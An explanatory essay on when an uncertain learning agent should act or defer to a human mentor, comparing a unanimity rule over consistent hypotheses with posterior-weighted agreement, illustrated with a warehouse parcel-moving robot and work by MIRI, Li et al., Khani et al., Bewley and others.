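# When should an uncertain agent act without asking? Unanimous agreement versus posterior-weighted agreement among hypotheses

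## The problem: several objectives fit the same training data

A machine-learning system that learns a task from examples has to extend what it learned to situations the examples did not cover. Usually it can do this in more than one way, because two descriptions of the task can agree on every training example and disagree about the next case. The examples then provide no basis for choosing between them. A system that only sorts photographs may mislabel one as a result, but an agent, meaning a system that takes actions, may competently do something its designers never wanted.

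One remedy is to let the agent ask a person to make the doubtful decisions and make the rest alone. This requires a rule for how much doubt should make the agent ask. A strict rule lets it act only if the action is acceptable under every hypothesis about its objective that fits the training data. A looser rule lets it act if the hypotheses under which the action is acceptable are together probable enough. The choice between these rules matters most when an improbable hypothesis predicts that the action will do serious harm.

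### The tank parable

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem with an old story. The US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They look through the pictures and find that all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to sort the pictures by brightness.

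Both "Soviet or American" and "bright or dark" match every label in that training set, and brightness is a much simpler boundary to find. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that could detect that its training data contained no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and query the user about such an image.

The story is a parable, as Taylor and colleagues say. In their source, a 1992 article quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus already speak of a "legend" and give a different plot, in which the network has to tell woods with tanks from the same woods without them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many more versions, with giveaways that include the weather, the angle of the shadows and the way a laboratory developed the film. It concludes that the event probably never happened and that the tale probably grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference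 in the 1960s.

This effect is easy to produce on purpose. In a post for the company Aligned AI, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe fine-tuning an existing image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The model separated the training pictures perfectly. But on new pictures, where brightness and tanks were less closely linked, most of those it labeled "tank" contained no tank. The company's software then found a second feature that also accounted for the original labels, and a classifier built on that feature sorted the new pictures correctly. The post is weak evidence about how reliably software can find such alternatives, because it does not describe the method and the researchers chose the bias themselves. It does show that two rules can fit the same labels and classify new images differently. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues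 about a less contrived case, though it is only an anecdote. A classifier in his laboratory identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. People had made the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles to tell the bugs apart.

Training data can be ambiguous even when the photographs are taken carefully. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk by Jessica Taylor, describes a classifier that learns "cat" from pictures of house cats and dogs. People know from experience outside the training set that wild cats are also cats, but the classifier may be unable to infer this, however well it classifies the pictures it has seen.

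The same gap is more serious for objectives. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, an earlier MIRI agenda, imagine a training set that labels many observations of happy humans "good" and many observations of needless suffering "bad". They suggest that the simplest generalisation may be that people value human-shaped things that mimic happiness. An agent with that objective might build many simple animatronic figures. More examples would help only if they varied the right feature, and nobody knows how to list every feature that matters to people. But not every ambiguity is worth asking about. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it matters a good deal whether the human-shaped things are human, but hardly at all whether there is a breeze.

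### Hypotheses, probabilities and deferral

A *hypothesis* is a candidate account of what the designers want or of how the world works, complete enough to settle for each possible action whether the agent should take it. "Sort by tank type" is one hypothesis and "sort by brightness" another. Let H stand for all the hypotheses that the agent considers and D for the data it has seen. The *version space* V is the set of hypotheses that fit all of the data:

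V = { h in H : h agrees with every example in D }

Members of V are also called consistent hypotheses. *Concept Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, illustrates how V shrinks with the task of learning on which days somebody enjoys a water sport, from six attributes such as sky, wind and humidity. There are 973 possible hypotheses of a simple form, and four labelled days reduce them to six. A system that then picks one of the six and discards the others no longer has the information that its choice was a guess.

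The *prior* P(h) is the probability that the agent gives hypothesis h before it takes the data into account, and the *posterior* P(h | D) is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them: multiply each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. In the simplest setting the labels contain no errors and each hypothesis gives a definite verdict on each example. A hypothesis then either fits or fails, and the rule reduces to

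P(h | D) = P(h) / (sum of P(g) over all g in V), if h is in V; otherwise 0.

Such data can eliminate hypotheses but cannot change the relative odds of those that remain. If the brightness hypothesis was ten times as probable as the tank-type hypothesis at the start, it is still ten times as probable after any number of sunny photos of Soviet tanks.

An agent *defers* when it hands a decision to a *mentor*, a human or other trusted policy. *Coverage* is the share of decisions on which the agent acts without deferring. An agent that always defers makes no mistakes of its own, but its coverage is zero. The term comes from research on classifiers that may decline to classify. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the central problem in that field as trading coverage for accuracy.

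### The two rules

Write h(x, a) = 1 if hypothesis h approves action a in situation x, and h(x, a) = 0 if it rejects the action. The *unanimity rule* is then:

take action a in situation x if h(x, a) = 1 for every h in V; otherwise defer.

The *posterior-weighted rule* adds up the probability of the approving hypotheses and compares it with a threshold τ, for example 0.99:

take action a in situation x if the sum of P(h | D) × h(x, a) over all h in V is at least τ; otherwise defer.

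The *dissenting mass* is 1 minus this sum, which is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that reject the action. A threshold of 0.99 tolerates a dissenting mass of up to 0.01. If V is finite and every member has nonzero posterior probability, setting τ to 1 makes the posterior-weighted rule equivalent to the unanimity rule. At lower thresholds, the two rules can disagree. The unanimity rule requires only a list of hypotheses, while the posterior-weighted rule also requires a probability for each one, and someone has to justify those probabilities.

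Neither formula accounts for how bad a wrong action would be. The unanimity rule blocks an action if it is wrong under any hypothesis consistent with the training data, whether the predicted harm is a death or a scuffed box. The posterior-weighted rule weights that hypothesis by its probability, also regardless of the harm.

Both ideas appear in ordinary teaching material. In the water-sport example, all six surviving hypotheses classify one new day as suitable for the sport, and the lecture notes conclude that this classification must be correct. Two hypotheses classify another day as suitable and four as unsuitable, so the notes suggest a majority vote, or 67% confidence that the day is unsuitable. The first conclusion depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. The 67% figure also depends on realizability, and on the six hypotheses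 being equally probable.

### A robot that moves parcels

A small example makes the difference between the rules concrete. Engineers train a warehouse robot to move parcels. Every parcel it moved in training was both red and light, and nobody was nearby at the time. Suppose that four of the hypotheses it considers fit this record:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Red, light, nobody near | Red, light, person near | Red, heavy, nobody near |
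|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: move red parcels | 0.60 | move | move | move |
| B: move light parcels | 0.30 | move | move | leave |
| C: move parcels that are red and light | 0.09 | move | move | leave |
| D: move red parcels unless a person is near, when moving is harmful | 0.01 | move | leave | move |
| Total posterior for moving | | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Unanimity rule | | move | defer | defer |
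| Posterior-weighted rule, τ = 0.99 | | move | move | defer |

The posteriors in the table could have come from priors of 0.06, 0.03, 0.009 and 0.001 for A, B, C and D, with the remaining 0.9 on hypotheses such as "move heavy parcels" that the training record refuted. Dividing the four survivors' priors by their total of 0.1 gives the posteriors. D is sixty times less probable than A because its prior was sixty times lower. No observation has counted against D, since the robot has never worked near a person.

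In the training situation, a red, light parcel arrives and nobody is near. Moving it is acceptable under all four hypotheses, so the robot moves it under either rule.

Now the same parcel arrives while a person stands beside it. Moving it is acceptable under A, B and C, which together hold 99% of the posterior, but not under D. The posterior-weighted robot moves the parcel, though a threshold of 0.995 would have stopped it. The unanimous robot asks the mentor first, which takes a little of the mentor's time but prevents an injury if D is true.

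Asking also helps the robot with later parcels. If the mentor answers "move it", D drops out of the version space, and the robot never again needs to ask because people are nearby. If the mentor answers "leave it", A, B and C drop out, and D's posterior rises from 1% to 100%. The posterior-weighted robot moves the parcel without asking, so D stays at 1% for later parcels unless the robot receives data about an injury.

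With a red, heavy parcel and nobody near, A and D approve and B and C reject, 61% against 39%. That is far short of any sensible threshold, so both rules defer. If the mentor answers "Move it", B and C are removed, leaving A at about 98.4% and D at about 1.6%. D's share now exceeds the 1% that the threshold tolerates, so from then on the posterior-weighted robot asks before it moves a red, light parcel beside a person. Whether it has already moved one there depends on which parcel arrived first. If the mentor answers "Leave it", A and D are removed, and B and C both approve of moving red, light parcels whoever is standing there. The robot's list contained no version of B or C with an exception for people, so an answer about weight has removed the only hypothesis that took people into account.

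If the three situations were equally common, coverage would be one third under the unanimity rule and two thirds under the posterior-weighted rule before the mentor answered any questions. In a real warehouse, the figures would depend largely on how often people walk past.

### How the question entered AI safety

The strict rule came into AI safety from work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set out a framework, KWIK, in which a learner may answer "I don't know" but must be accurate whenever it gives any other answer. They designed it for settings in which the learner's own behaviour affects which examples it sees next. They suggested that it could also help wherever mistakes have serious consequences, but they were not writing about the dangers of highly capable AI.

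Soares and Fallenstein made the link to objectives in 2014 under the heading "ambiguity identification". They asked for systems that find the dimensions on which the training data give no information and question their operators about them. Two years later, Taylor and colleagues called the problem *inductive ambiguity identification* and defined it as developing robust techniques by which a system detects such ambiguities automatically and queries the user only when necessary. This last condition rules out a system that always asks.

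Taylor and colleagues' agenda lists both a Bayesian and a KWIK approach. A Bayesian tank classifier might have a variable for how much light levels matter to the label. If it had never seen light and tank type vary separately, it would stay uncertain about that variable, and so would be especially uncertain about a picture whose label depended on it. Taylor and colleagues think the difficulty is having the right variables in the first place. A KWIK classifier would treat "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness" as separate hypotheses, and would defer on a bright picture of an American tank because the two disagree. But efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes of hypotheses, and their guarantees require realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those considered. Taylor says in a talk that the actual universe will not be among the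 hypotheses, because a hypothesis has to fit inside the system that considers it.

Taylor and colleagues do not choose between the families, and they allow that a system might represent ambiguity without separate hypotheses, for instance through one joint probability distribution over the answers to every possible question. They are firmer about the standard a solution should meet. They have in mind guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. They reject conformal prediction, an established statistical method, partly because a set of answers that contains the truth 95% of the time is not good enough when a single error could be very harmful.

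## The case for requiring every consistent hypothesis to agree

Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee of zero significant mistakes. The unanimity rule provides one if the mentor's answers contain no errors and the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. The proof is short and uses no probabilities.

### The enumeration algorithm

Li and colleagues call the procedure the *enumeration algorithm*. It works for any finite set of hypotheses H:

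1. Put every hypothesis in H into the version space V.
2. When a new situation arrives, compute the verdict of each hypothesis in V.
3. If the verdicts are all the same, follow them.
4. If they differ, defer to the mentor, then delete from V every hypothesis whose verdict differed from the mentor's answer.

Step 3 applies whether the hypotheses all approve an action or all reject it. If they all reject it, the agent doesn't take the action and doesn't ask, because the mentor's answer would not delete any hypotheses.

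Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar that has n regular patrons. One, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner doesn't know who these two are, but sees who is present and has to predict whether a fight will break out. Each hypothesis names one instigator and one peacemaker, so there are n(n − 1) hypotheses.

With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses. Suppose Ann and Bob come on the first night. The two hypotheses that make Cal the peacemaker predict a fight and the other four predict peace, so the learner defers. A fight breaks out, so Cal must be the peacemaker and either Ann or Bob the instigator. If Ann and Cal come the next night, both remaining hypotheses predict peace, so the learner can predict peace without knowing who starts the fights. It has to defer once more, on the first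 night that Ann or Bob comes alone, and after that only one hypothesis is left.

With ten patrons there are 90 hypotheses, and the learner defers at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might have to defer 1,024 times.

### Why the agent never acts wrongly

Let h* be the true hypothesis. V starts as the whole of H, so it contains h*. The agent deletes a hypothesis only if its verdict differs from the mentor's answer, and the mentor's answer is always the verdict of h*. So the agent never deletes h*. Whenever all the members of V agree, they agree with h*, and the agent does the right thing.

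The number of deferrals also has a limit. The agent defers only when the hypotheses in V give at least two different verdicts, so whatever the mentor answers, the agent deletes at least one hypothesis. Since h* always remains, the agent defers at most |H| − 1 times. The parcel robot, with four hypotheses left after training, would ask at most three questions in its working life. With a realistic list of hypotheses, the limit can be too high to be useful in practice.

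No rule with the same guarantee as unanimity can act more often on the same information, as Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) point out in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. If a rule lets the agent take an action that is right under one consistent hypothesis and wrong under another, the action may be wrong, because the data don't rule out the second hypothesis. Anyone who wants certainty and has only the data and the list of hypotheses therefore has to accept all of the unanimity rule's deferrals.

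The proof makes no assumption about where the situations come from. Many guarantees in statistical learning require that training cases and later cases come independently from the same distribution, an assumption that fails when a tank classifier trained on sunny days is used on a cloudy one. Even an adversary who chose every situation could do no worse than make the agent ask |H| − 1 questions. The lack of a distributional assumption matters for an agent because its actions affect what it sees next.

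Li and colleagues give an example of how a learner that relies on its best guess can go wrong for this reason. An agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It tries the middle path, which costs 13 in total, and estimates that the weights are 1, 1 and 1, which fits every cost it has seen. With these weights the other two paths would cost 14 each, so it takes the middle path forever. The top path actually costs 12, but the agent cannot learn this from the middle path. A KWIK learner would recognize that its data do not determine the cost of one step on the top path. It would then try that path, since doing so is harmless here, whereas an agent that could do damage would ask.

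The proof does not use a prior either. In the warehouse, the posterior-weighted robot moved a parcel beside a person only because hypothesis D, which forbids this, had a low enough prior. The unanimous robot asks first regardless of D's prior, as long as D is on the list.

### Checking agreement without listing the hypotheses

Most interesting sets of hypotheses are too large to list. In *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, Balsubramani (2015) notes that storing every member of the version space can take exponential memory. But some problems have enough structure for the agent to check agreement without listing the hypotheses. In the path example, a step with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 2 under every consistent set of weights, because [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], and the agent has already observed that those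 cost 3 and 1.

Khani and colleagues used the same idea to translate English questions into database queries. They wanted a system that would answer "don't know" rather than give a wrong answer to a question such as how many painkillers to take. In their simplest model, each word always contributes the same symbols to the query, but the training examples do not show which word contributed which symbol. A system that has seen the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa" can work out the query for "area of Ohio" by subtracting "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and adding "area of Iowa".

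In matrix form, each row of S counts the words in one training question, and the matching row of T counts the symbols in its query. A hypothesis is a matrix M that specifies how many of each symbol each word contributes, and it is consistent if SM = T. Now take a new question with word counts x. If x is a combination of the training questions, x = αS for some row of coefficients α, then for every consistent M

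xM = αSM = αT.

All the consistent hypotheses therefore give the same query, and the system can compute it from the training data alone. If x is not such a combination, some consistent matrices give different queries for it, so the system defers. The system never has to list the matrices, of which there can be infinitely many.

This version lets M contain fractions and negative numbers, so it includes hypotheses that make no linguistic sense. These extra hypotheses don't harm accuracy, because they can only add disagreement, but they can reduce coverage. Khani and colleagues also describe a version that rules out negative numbers and checks agreement by comparing only two consistent matrices, the second drawn at random from a small ball around the first. If any two consistent matrices disagree about a question, these two will disagree about it with probability 1.

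Khani and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with 50 words, 20 symbols and 120 training examples. The unanimous system made no errors. For comparison, they fitted a single matrix by least squares and let it answer only when its outputs were close to whole numbers. On the training subset least favourable to it, this system made errors at every threshold setting, so a threshold on one model's apparent confidence did not protect against unrepresentative training data.

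They then used GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. On the test questions, the system's coverage was 70% for recovering the right symbols and 59% for recovering the complete query, and every answer it gave was correct. The best system of the time got 91.1% right but had no way to identify which of its answers were wrong.

The guarantee did not strictly apply to GeoQuery, because real questions do not fit the model exactly. Khani and colleagues used pairs of neighbouring words to capture some context, merged two of the symbols and dropped training examples that the model could not fit. The perfect score is therefore an experimental result. The 59% amounts to about 165 complete queries, and a system with a true error rate of nearly 2% could get all of them right by luck.

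### What has followed

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) and *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) extend the theory to a harder setting, in which an adversary inserts some of the cases the learner faces. Both keep the version space. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) analyses a learner that can act while some hypotheses still disagree. It defers only if, whichever label is correct, more than three quarters of the version space's estimated complexity would remain. This learner defers less often, but it is no longer guaranteed to make no mistakes.

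Researchers working with large language models also use unanimity, but they usually mean agreement among several models or among several answers from one model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), for example, three models judged whether proofs were correct. On 600 held-out cases, requiring all three to pass a proof gave a precision of 0.861, compared with 0.776 for a majority vote, but it also rejected more correct proofs.

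Agreement of this kind does not guarantee a correct answer, however. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered 1,700 questions eight times each, with the candidate answers in different orders. When a language model chose the same answer all eight times, it was still wrong in 17.8% to 21.5% of cases, depending on the model. Jev, the system under study, was wrong in over 36% of such cases. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes one cause in medicine, an error in the training data that leads every sample from a model to the same false answer.

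Taking eight answers from one trained network is closer to consulting one hypothesis eight times than to consulting every hypothesis that fits the training data. Other hypotheses may fit the data equally well and contradict all eight answers, but they are not consulted. Khani and colleagues could rely on two matrices only because they had proved that those two would disagree whenever any in the whole set did.

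### Bewley's rule: keep the status quo unless every distribution favours a change

Economists have a version of the unanimity rule that also takes account of how much is at stake. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's decision maker has a set Π of probability distributions instead of a single one, and keeps to the status quo q unless an alternative a is better under all of them:

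choose a over q only if E_π[u(a)] > E_π[u(q)] for every π in Π,

where u is utility and E_π is the expected value under distribution π. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains why this is known as a unanimity rule: if each distribution is the opinion of an expert, the experts all have to agree. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of an established medical treatment as q and a new one as a. For a learning agent, deferring to the mentor takes the place of q.

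Suppose that moving a parcel without asking saves one unit of the mentor's time, and that an injury is as bad as losing 500 units. The engineers agree only that the probability of the move injuring the person beside the parcel is between 0.1% and 2%. At 0.1%, moving the parcel is better than asking by about 0.5 units, but at 2% it is worse by about 9, so the robot asks. If the worst outcome were a scuffed box, as bad as losing 10 units, moving the parcel would be better across the whole range, and the robot would move it. The plain unanimity rule would make the robot ask in both cases.

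The result depends on how wide Π is. If Π contains a single distribution, Bewley's rule becomes ordinary expected-utility reasoning, with a preference for the status quo only in a tie. If Π includes, for each hypothesis in V, a distribution that assigns it probability 1, the action has to be better than deferring under every hypothesis. This is the unanimity rule, with approval defined as being better than deferring. Any choice of Π between these extremes needs a justification, just as a prior does.

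Bewley calls the preference for the status quo *inertia*, and the obvious objection is that a decision maker with a wide Π will hardly ever change anything. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) raises this objection to requiring agreement across all scenarios, which it calls a demanding standard that leaves many pairs of options unranked. It proposes comparing only the options' worst cases with each other and their best cases with each other. This lets the decision maker rank more pairs, though with less conviction.

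Bewley claims only that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it. He also argues that inertia prevents a kind of exploitation. Someone who chooses haphazardly between options he cannot rank might pay a little to swap A for B, then swap B for C and C for A, and end up where he started with less money. If he swaps only when the new option is better under every distribution, no series of swaps can lead him back to the start.

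But inertia can leave an agent worse off, as Bewley's example shows. Someone borrows against an uncertain future income and ignores the small chance that he will later be offered insurance against a low income. When the offer comes, buying insurance is not better under every distribution in his set, so he declines. If he had planned for the offer, he could have borrowed slightly more and bought a little insurance, which would have been better under all of them. The agreement requirement would have allowed this plan, so the loss came from his failure to consider it in advance.

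In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that a preference for the status quo is sometimes fully rational. One ground he discusses is that existing things of value may deserve protection. This does little to justify deferral, which is useful only for what it prevents or what the agent learns from it.

A better reply is that deferring does not keep things as they are. An investor who turns down an uncertain opportunity may learn nothing, but an agent that defers gets a decision from the mentor, who can approve the new action at once. In the noise-free case, the answer also removes at least one hypothesis, so the agent cannot hesitate over the same disagreement forever. This reply holds only if the mentor answers in time. If a shelf is about to fall on somebody, the robot has no safe status quo, because waiting for an answer is dangerous too.

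### Trivial disagreements

Another objection is that the unanimity rule treats every disagreement as equally important. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that has learned from labelled examples which outcomes people value. It spends the first week asking the programmers about wind patterns and the second asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things need to have brains, the programmers have lost interest. Limiting the total number of questions does little to help if the important one comes last.

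The usual remedy is to let small differences count as agreement. Li and colleagues do this in KWIK for numerical predictions by counting an answer as correct if it is within ε of the truth. One of their algorithms combines two learners, each accurate to within ε/4 with high probability. If the two predictions differ by no more than ε, which Li and colleagues call "sufficiently consistent", the algorithm returns their average. Otherwise it defers. The average is at most ε/2 from either prediction, and at least one prediction is within ε/4 of the truth, so the error is at most 3ε/4.

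The same idea extends to actions if each hypothesis gives a value instead of a plain yes or no. Let v_h(x, a) be how much better action a is than deferring, according to hypothesis h. The tolerant rule is then:

take action a in situation x if v_h(x, a) ≥ −ε for every h in V; otherwise defer.

If ε is 0.1, a hypothesis under which an outcome is 0.01 worse because it happens on a mountain no longer triggers a question, but the agent still asks if, under some hypothesis, the outcome is 1,000 worse because nobody involved has a brain. As long as the true hypothesis is in V, no single action can be more than ε worse than deferring.

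This weaker guarantee has two drawbacks. The hypotheses need a common scale of value, so that a loss of 0.1 means the same under each of them. Small losses can also add up. Over 10,000 actions, a tolerance of 0.1 could allow a total loss of 1,000, as much as the single disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

Where a system allows for error also matters. Khani and colleagues considered tolerating errors in the training data by accepting every matrix that nearly fitted it. This failed when the entries could be any real numbers. Any matrix with room to spare could change slightly in every direction and still fit, so the accepted matrices never agreed exactly on any question. Restricting the entries to whole numbers solved the problem by removing these small variations. The system then kept its perfect precision on artificial data with altered labels, though its coverage fell as more labels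 were altered.

The tolerance ε does not determine which of the larger disagreements the agent should ask about first. Soares suggests that a system with a good model of people might already have the information to infer that they care more about brains than breezes, but he does not know how to make it use that information correctly. Using such a model to order the questions is safer than using it to decide which actions to take without asking. If the model is wrong, the agent asks the mentor about wind before brains, but it still takes no action that any remaining hypothesis rejects by more than ε.

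## The case for weighing hypotheses by their posterior probability

Tolerating small differences in value does not help when a hypothesis that is almost certainly false predicts a large loss. Such hypotheses are easy to invent. "Move red parcels, except on the third of March, when moving them is disastrous" fits the warehouse record as well as hypothesis A does, if no training took place on that date. Under the unanimity rule, having this hypothesis on the list is enough to stop the robot every third of March.

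Few people would take this hypothesis as seriously as A, because it contains an exception that nothing in the record suggests. A prior can express that judgement by giving simpler hypotheses more probability. The unanimity rule ignores the judgement because it gives every hypothesis on the list equal weight.

*Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers* (Freund, Mansour and Schapire, 2004) mentions an extreme case in which the list of hypotheses contains every possible way of labelling a finite set of cases. Suppose the robot can tell only whether a parcel is red, whether it is heavy, and whether a person is near. That makes eight situations and 256 possible hypotheses. Training settles one situation and leaves 128 hypotheses. In each of the other seven situations, moving the parcel is acceptable under 64 of these hypotheses and unacceptable under the other 64. A robot that requires unanimity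 has to ask about each of those situations separately. Giving all 128 hypotheses the same weight is no better, because the vote is always tied. But if the prior favours simple hypotheses, a weighted vote can settle some of the new situations.

A designer who uses the unanimity rule also needs such a preference, and applies it by leaving far-fetched hypotheses off the list, which amounts to giving them a prior of zero. The posterior-weighted rule lets the designer keep those hypotheses at a low probability that later evidence can raise, but its decisions then depend on the weights.

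### Vote share, mutual information and expected loss

Researchers measure disagreement among hypotheses in several ways, which can lead to opposite decisions about when to ask. The posterior-weighted rule uses the *vote share*, the total posterior probability of the hypotheses under which the action is acceptable. The vote share is 99% for the light parcel beside a person and 61% for the heavy one.

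*Mutual information* measures how much the agent can expect the mentor's answer to tell it about which hypothesis is true. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used it to choose which examples a person should label. They called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. If y is the answer and h the true hypothesis,

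mutual information = entropy of y − average over h of (entropy of y given h).

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. The first term is the agent's whole uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis, for instance because the mentor answers erratically. Every hypothesis in the warehouse example gives a definite verdict, so the second term is zero and the calculation needs only the vote shares:

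- person near: −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits
- heavy parcel: −0.61 log₂ 0.61 − 0.39 log₂ 0.39 = 0.96 bits

The robot's uncertainty about its four hypotheses is 1.34 bits, so asking about the heavy parcel would on average remove most of it.

The second term matters when answers are noisy. If the mentor approved certain parcels at random half the time under every hypothesis, the robot's uncertainty about the answer would be 1 bit, the maximum, but it would learn nothing by asking. Houlsby and colleagues tested this with artificial data that included a block of noisy points. A method that used only the first term performed poorly on this data, though it matched BALD on data without noise.

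*Expected loss* also accounts for how bad an error would be. Suppose, as before, that asking takes one unit of the mentor's time and an injury is as bad as losing 500 units. Suppose also that moving a heavy parcel by mistake wastes two units, because somebody has to carry it back. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 500 = 5 units for moving the light parcel beside a person, and 0.39 × 2 = 0.78 units for moving the heavy parcel.

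| Measure | Red, light, person near | Red, heavy, nobody near |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share for moving | 99% | 61% |
| Mutual information | 0.08 bits | 0.96 bits |
| Expected loss from moving | 5 units | 0.78 units |
| Cost of asking | 1 unit | 1 unit |

The robot should ask about the heavy parcel if it decides by vote share or mutual information, but if it decides by expected loss, it should ask about the person and move the heavy parcel without asking. The expected-loss calculation covers only one parcel, however. If a hundred red, heavy parcels were on their way, a single question, at a loss of one unit, could prevent a hundred expected losses of 0.78, so the robot should ask about those parcels too.

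For a single decision, acting is better than asking when the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that oppose the action is less than the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error. The agreement required to act is therefore 99.8% where an error means an injury and 50% where it means carrying a parcel back. A fixed threshold of 99% is right only if the loss from an error is exactly a hundred times the loss from asking.

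Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision the agent has to make. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under the agent's own beliefs. If the agent has to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, this definition gives the variance. If it has to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, it gives the entropy. By the same reasoning, the dissenting mass is the right measure when the agent has to follow one side or the other and all errors are equally bad.

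The mentor's skill matters as well. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) argues that ambiguity alone is a poor reason for a classifier to defer, since deferral helps only where the expert does better than the model. Likewise, a mentor who knows no more than the robot about heavy parcels cannot reduce the 0.78.

Mutual information is still a good way to choose questions when the purpose is to learn. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses it to choose what to ask an expert about which variables cause which, and favours questions whose candidate answers are confident but conflict. But mutual information is a poor guide to whether acting is safe. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that asks only if the expected information gain exceeds the penalty for interacting. That agent would be much more likely to ask about the heavy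 parcel than about the person.

### What 99% agreement guarantees

The posterior-weighted rule has a guarantee of its own if the truth is drawn from the prior. This means that if the engineers equipped a great many warehouses, each hypothesis would be true in the share of them that the prior assigns to it. Bayes' rule then gives the correct probability of each hypothesis after the data, and

probability that the action is wrong = sum of P(h | D) over all h that reject it = dissenting mass.

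A robot that acts only at 99% agreement therefore has at most a 1% chance of being wrong on each decision. This chance is an average over warehouses. In a warehouse where hypothesis D is true, the robot is wrong every time it moves a red, light parcel beside a person.

How the risk adds up over many decisions depends on which hypotheses dissent. Suppose the robot takes fifty actions, each with a dissenting mass of 1%, and never finds out whether they were right. If the same hypothesis dissents every time, the probability of at least one error is still 1%, because everything depends on whether that one hypothesis is true. If fifty different hypotheses dissent once each, the probability is 50%. At most one of them can be true, so their probabilities simply add up. (Fifty independent risks of 1% would give about 39%.)

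The expected number of errors is 0.5 either way. A single dissenter gives a 1% chance of fifty errors, while fifty dissenters give a 50% chance of one error. The fifty errors are worse if the harms build on one another, and the single error is worse if one is enough to cause a disaster. Taylor and colleagues' standard of zero significant mistakes concerns the probability of any error, so limiting the risk of each decision is not enough to meet it. The robot could instead add up the probabilities of each distinct hypothesis it has overruled and start asking when the total reaches a limit. With a limit of 5%, it could overrule five of the fifty dissenters, or the same one indefinitely.

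These figures would change if the robot observed the results of its actions. If a single dissenter turned out to be true, the robot could make only one error, because the injury would refute all the other hypotheses. With fifty dissenters, each harmless action would refute one of them and slightly raise the others' share. After the first action, each of the remaining 49 would hold 1.01% of the posterior, so a robot with a 99% threshold would ask.

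All of this depends on the prior being right. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an action can be the best one given the agent's beliefs and still be bad, because the beliefs may not match reality.

### A guarantee without a true prior

Freund and colleagues proved a guarantee for weighted voting that does not assume that the truth is drawn from a prior, or even that any hypothesis is perfect. Their learner has m labelled examples and a finite list of hypotheses that answer yes or no. It works as follows:

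1. Compute each hypothesis's training error e(h), the share of the examples that it gets wrong.
2. Give it the weight w(h) = exp(−η e(h)), where η is a positive number chosen in advance.
3. For a new case x, add up the weights of the hypotheses that answer yes and of those that answer no, and compute L(x) = (1/η) ln(W_yes / W_no).
4. Answer yes if L(x) is above a threshold Δ and no if it is below −Δ. Otherwise defer.

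If η is 100, a hypothesis that gets 5% of the examples wrong has about 1/148 of the weight of one that gets them all right. The normalised weights look like a posterior from equal priors, but Freund and colleagues treat them as part of the procedure and do not claim that they are the real probabilities of anything.

Their guarantee concerns stability, meaning whether another training sample would have led to a different answer. Replacing one of the m examples changes each hypothesis's training error by at most 1/m, so it also changes (1/η) ln W_yes and (1/η) ln W_no by at most 1/m each. A standard inequality for quantities that depend only slightly on each example then shows that L(x) is very probably close to its ideal value, the one it would have if the learner knew every hypothesis's true error rate. This argument does not depend on the number of hypotheses. If L(x) is further from zero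 than Δ, it probably has the same sign as the ideal value.

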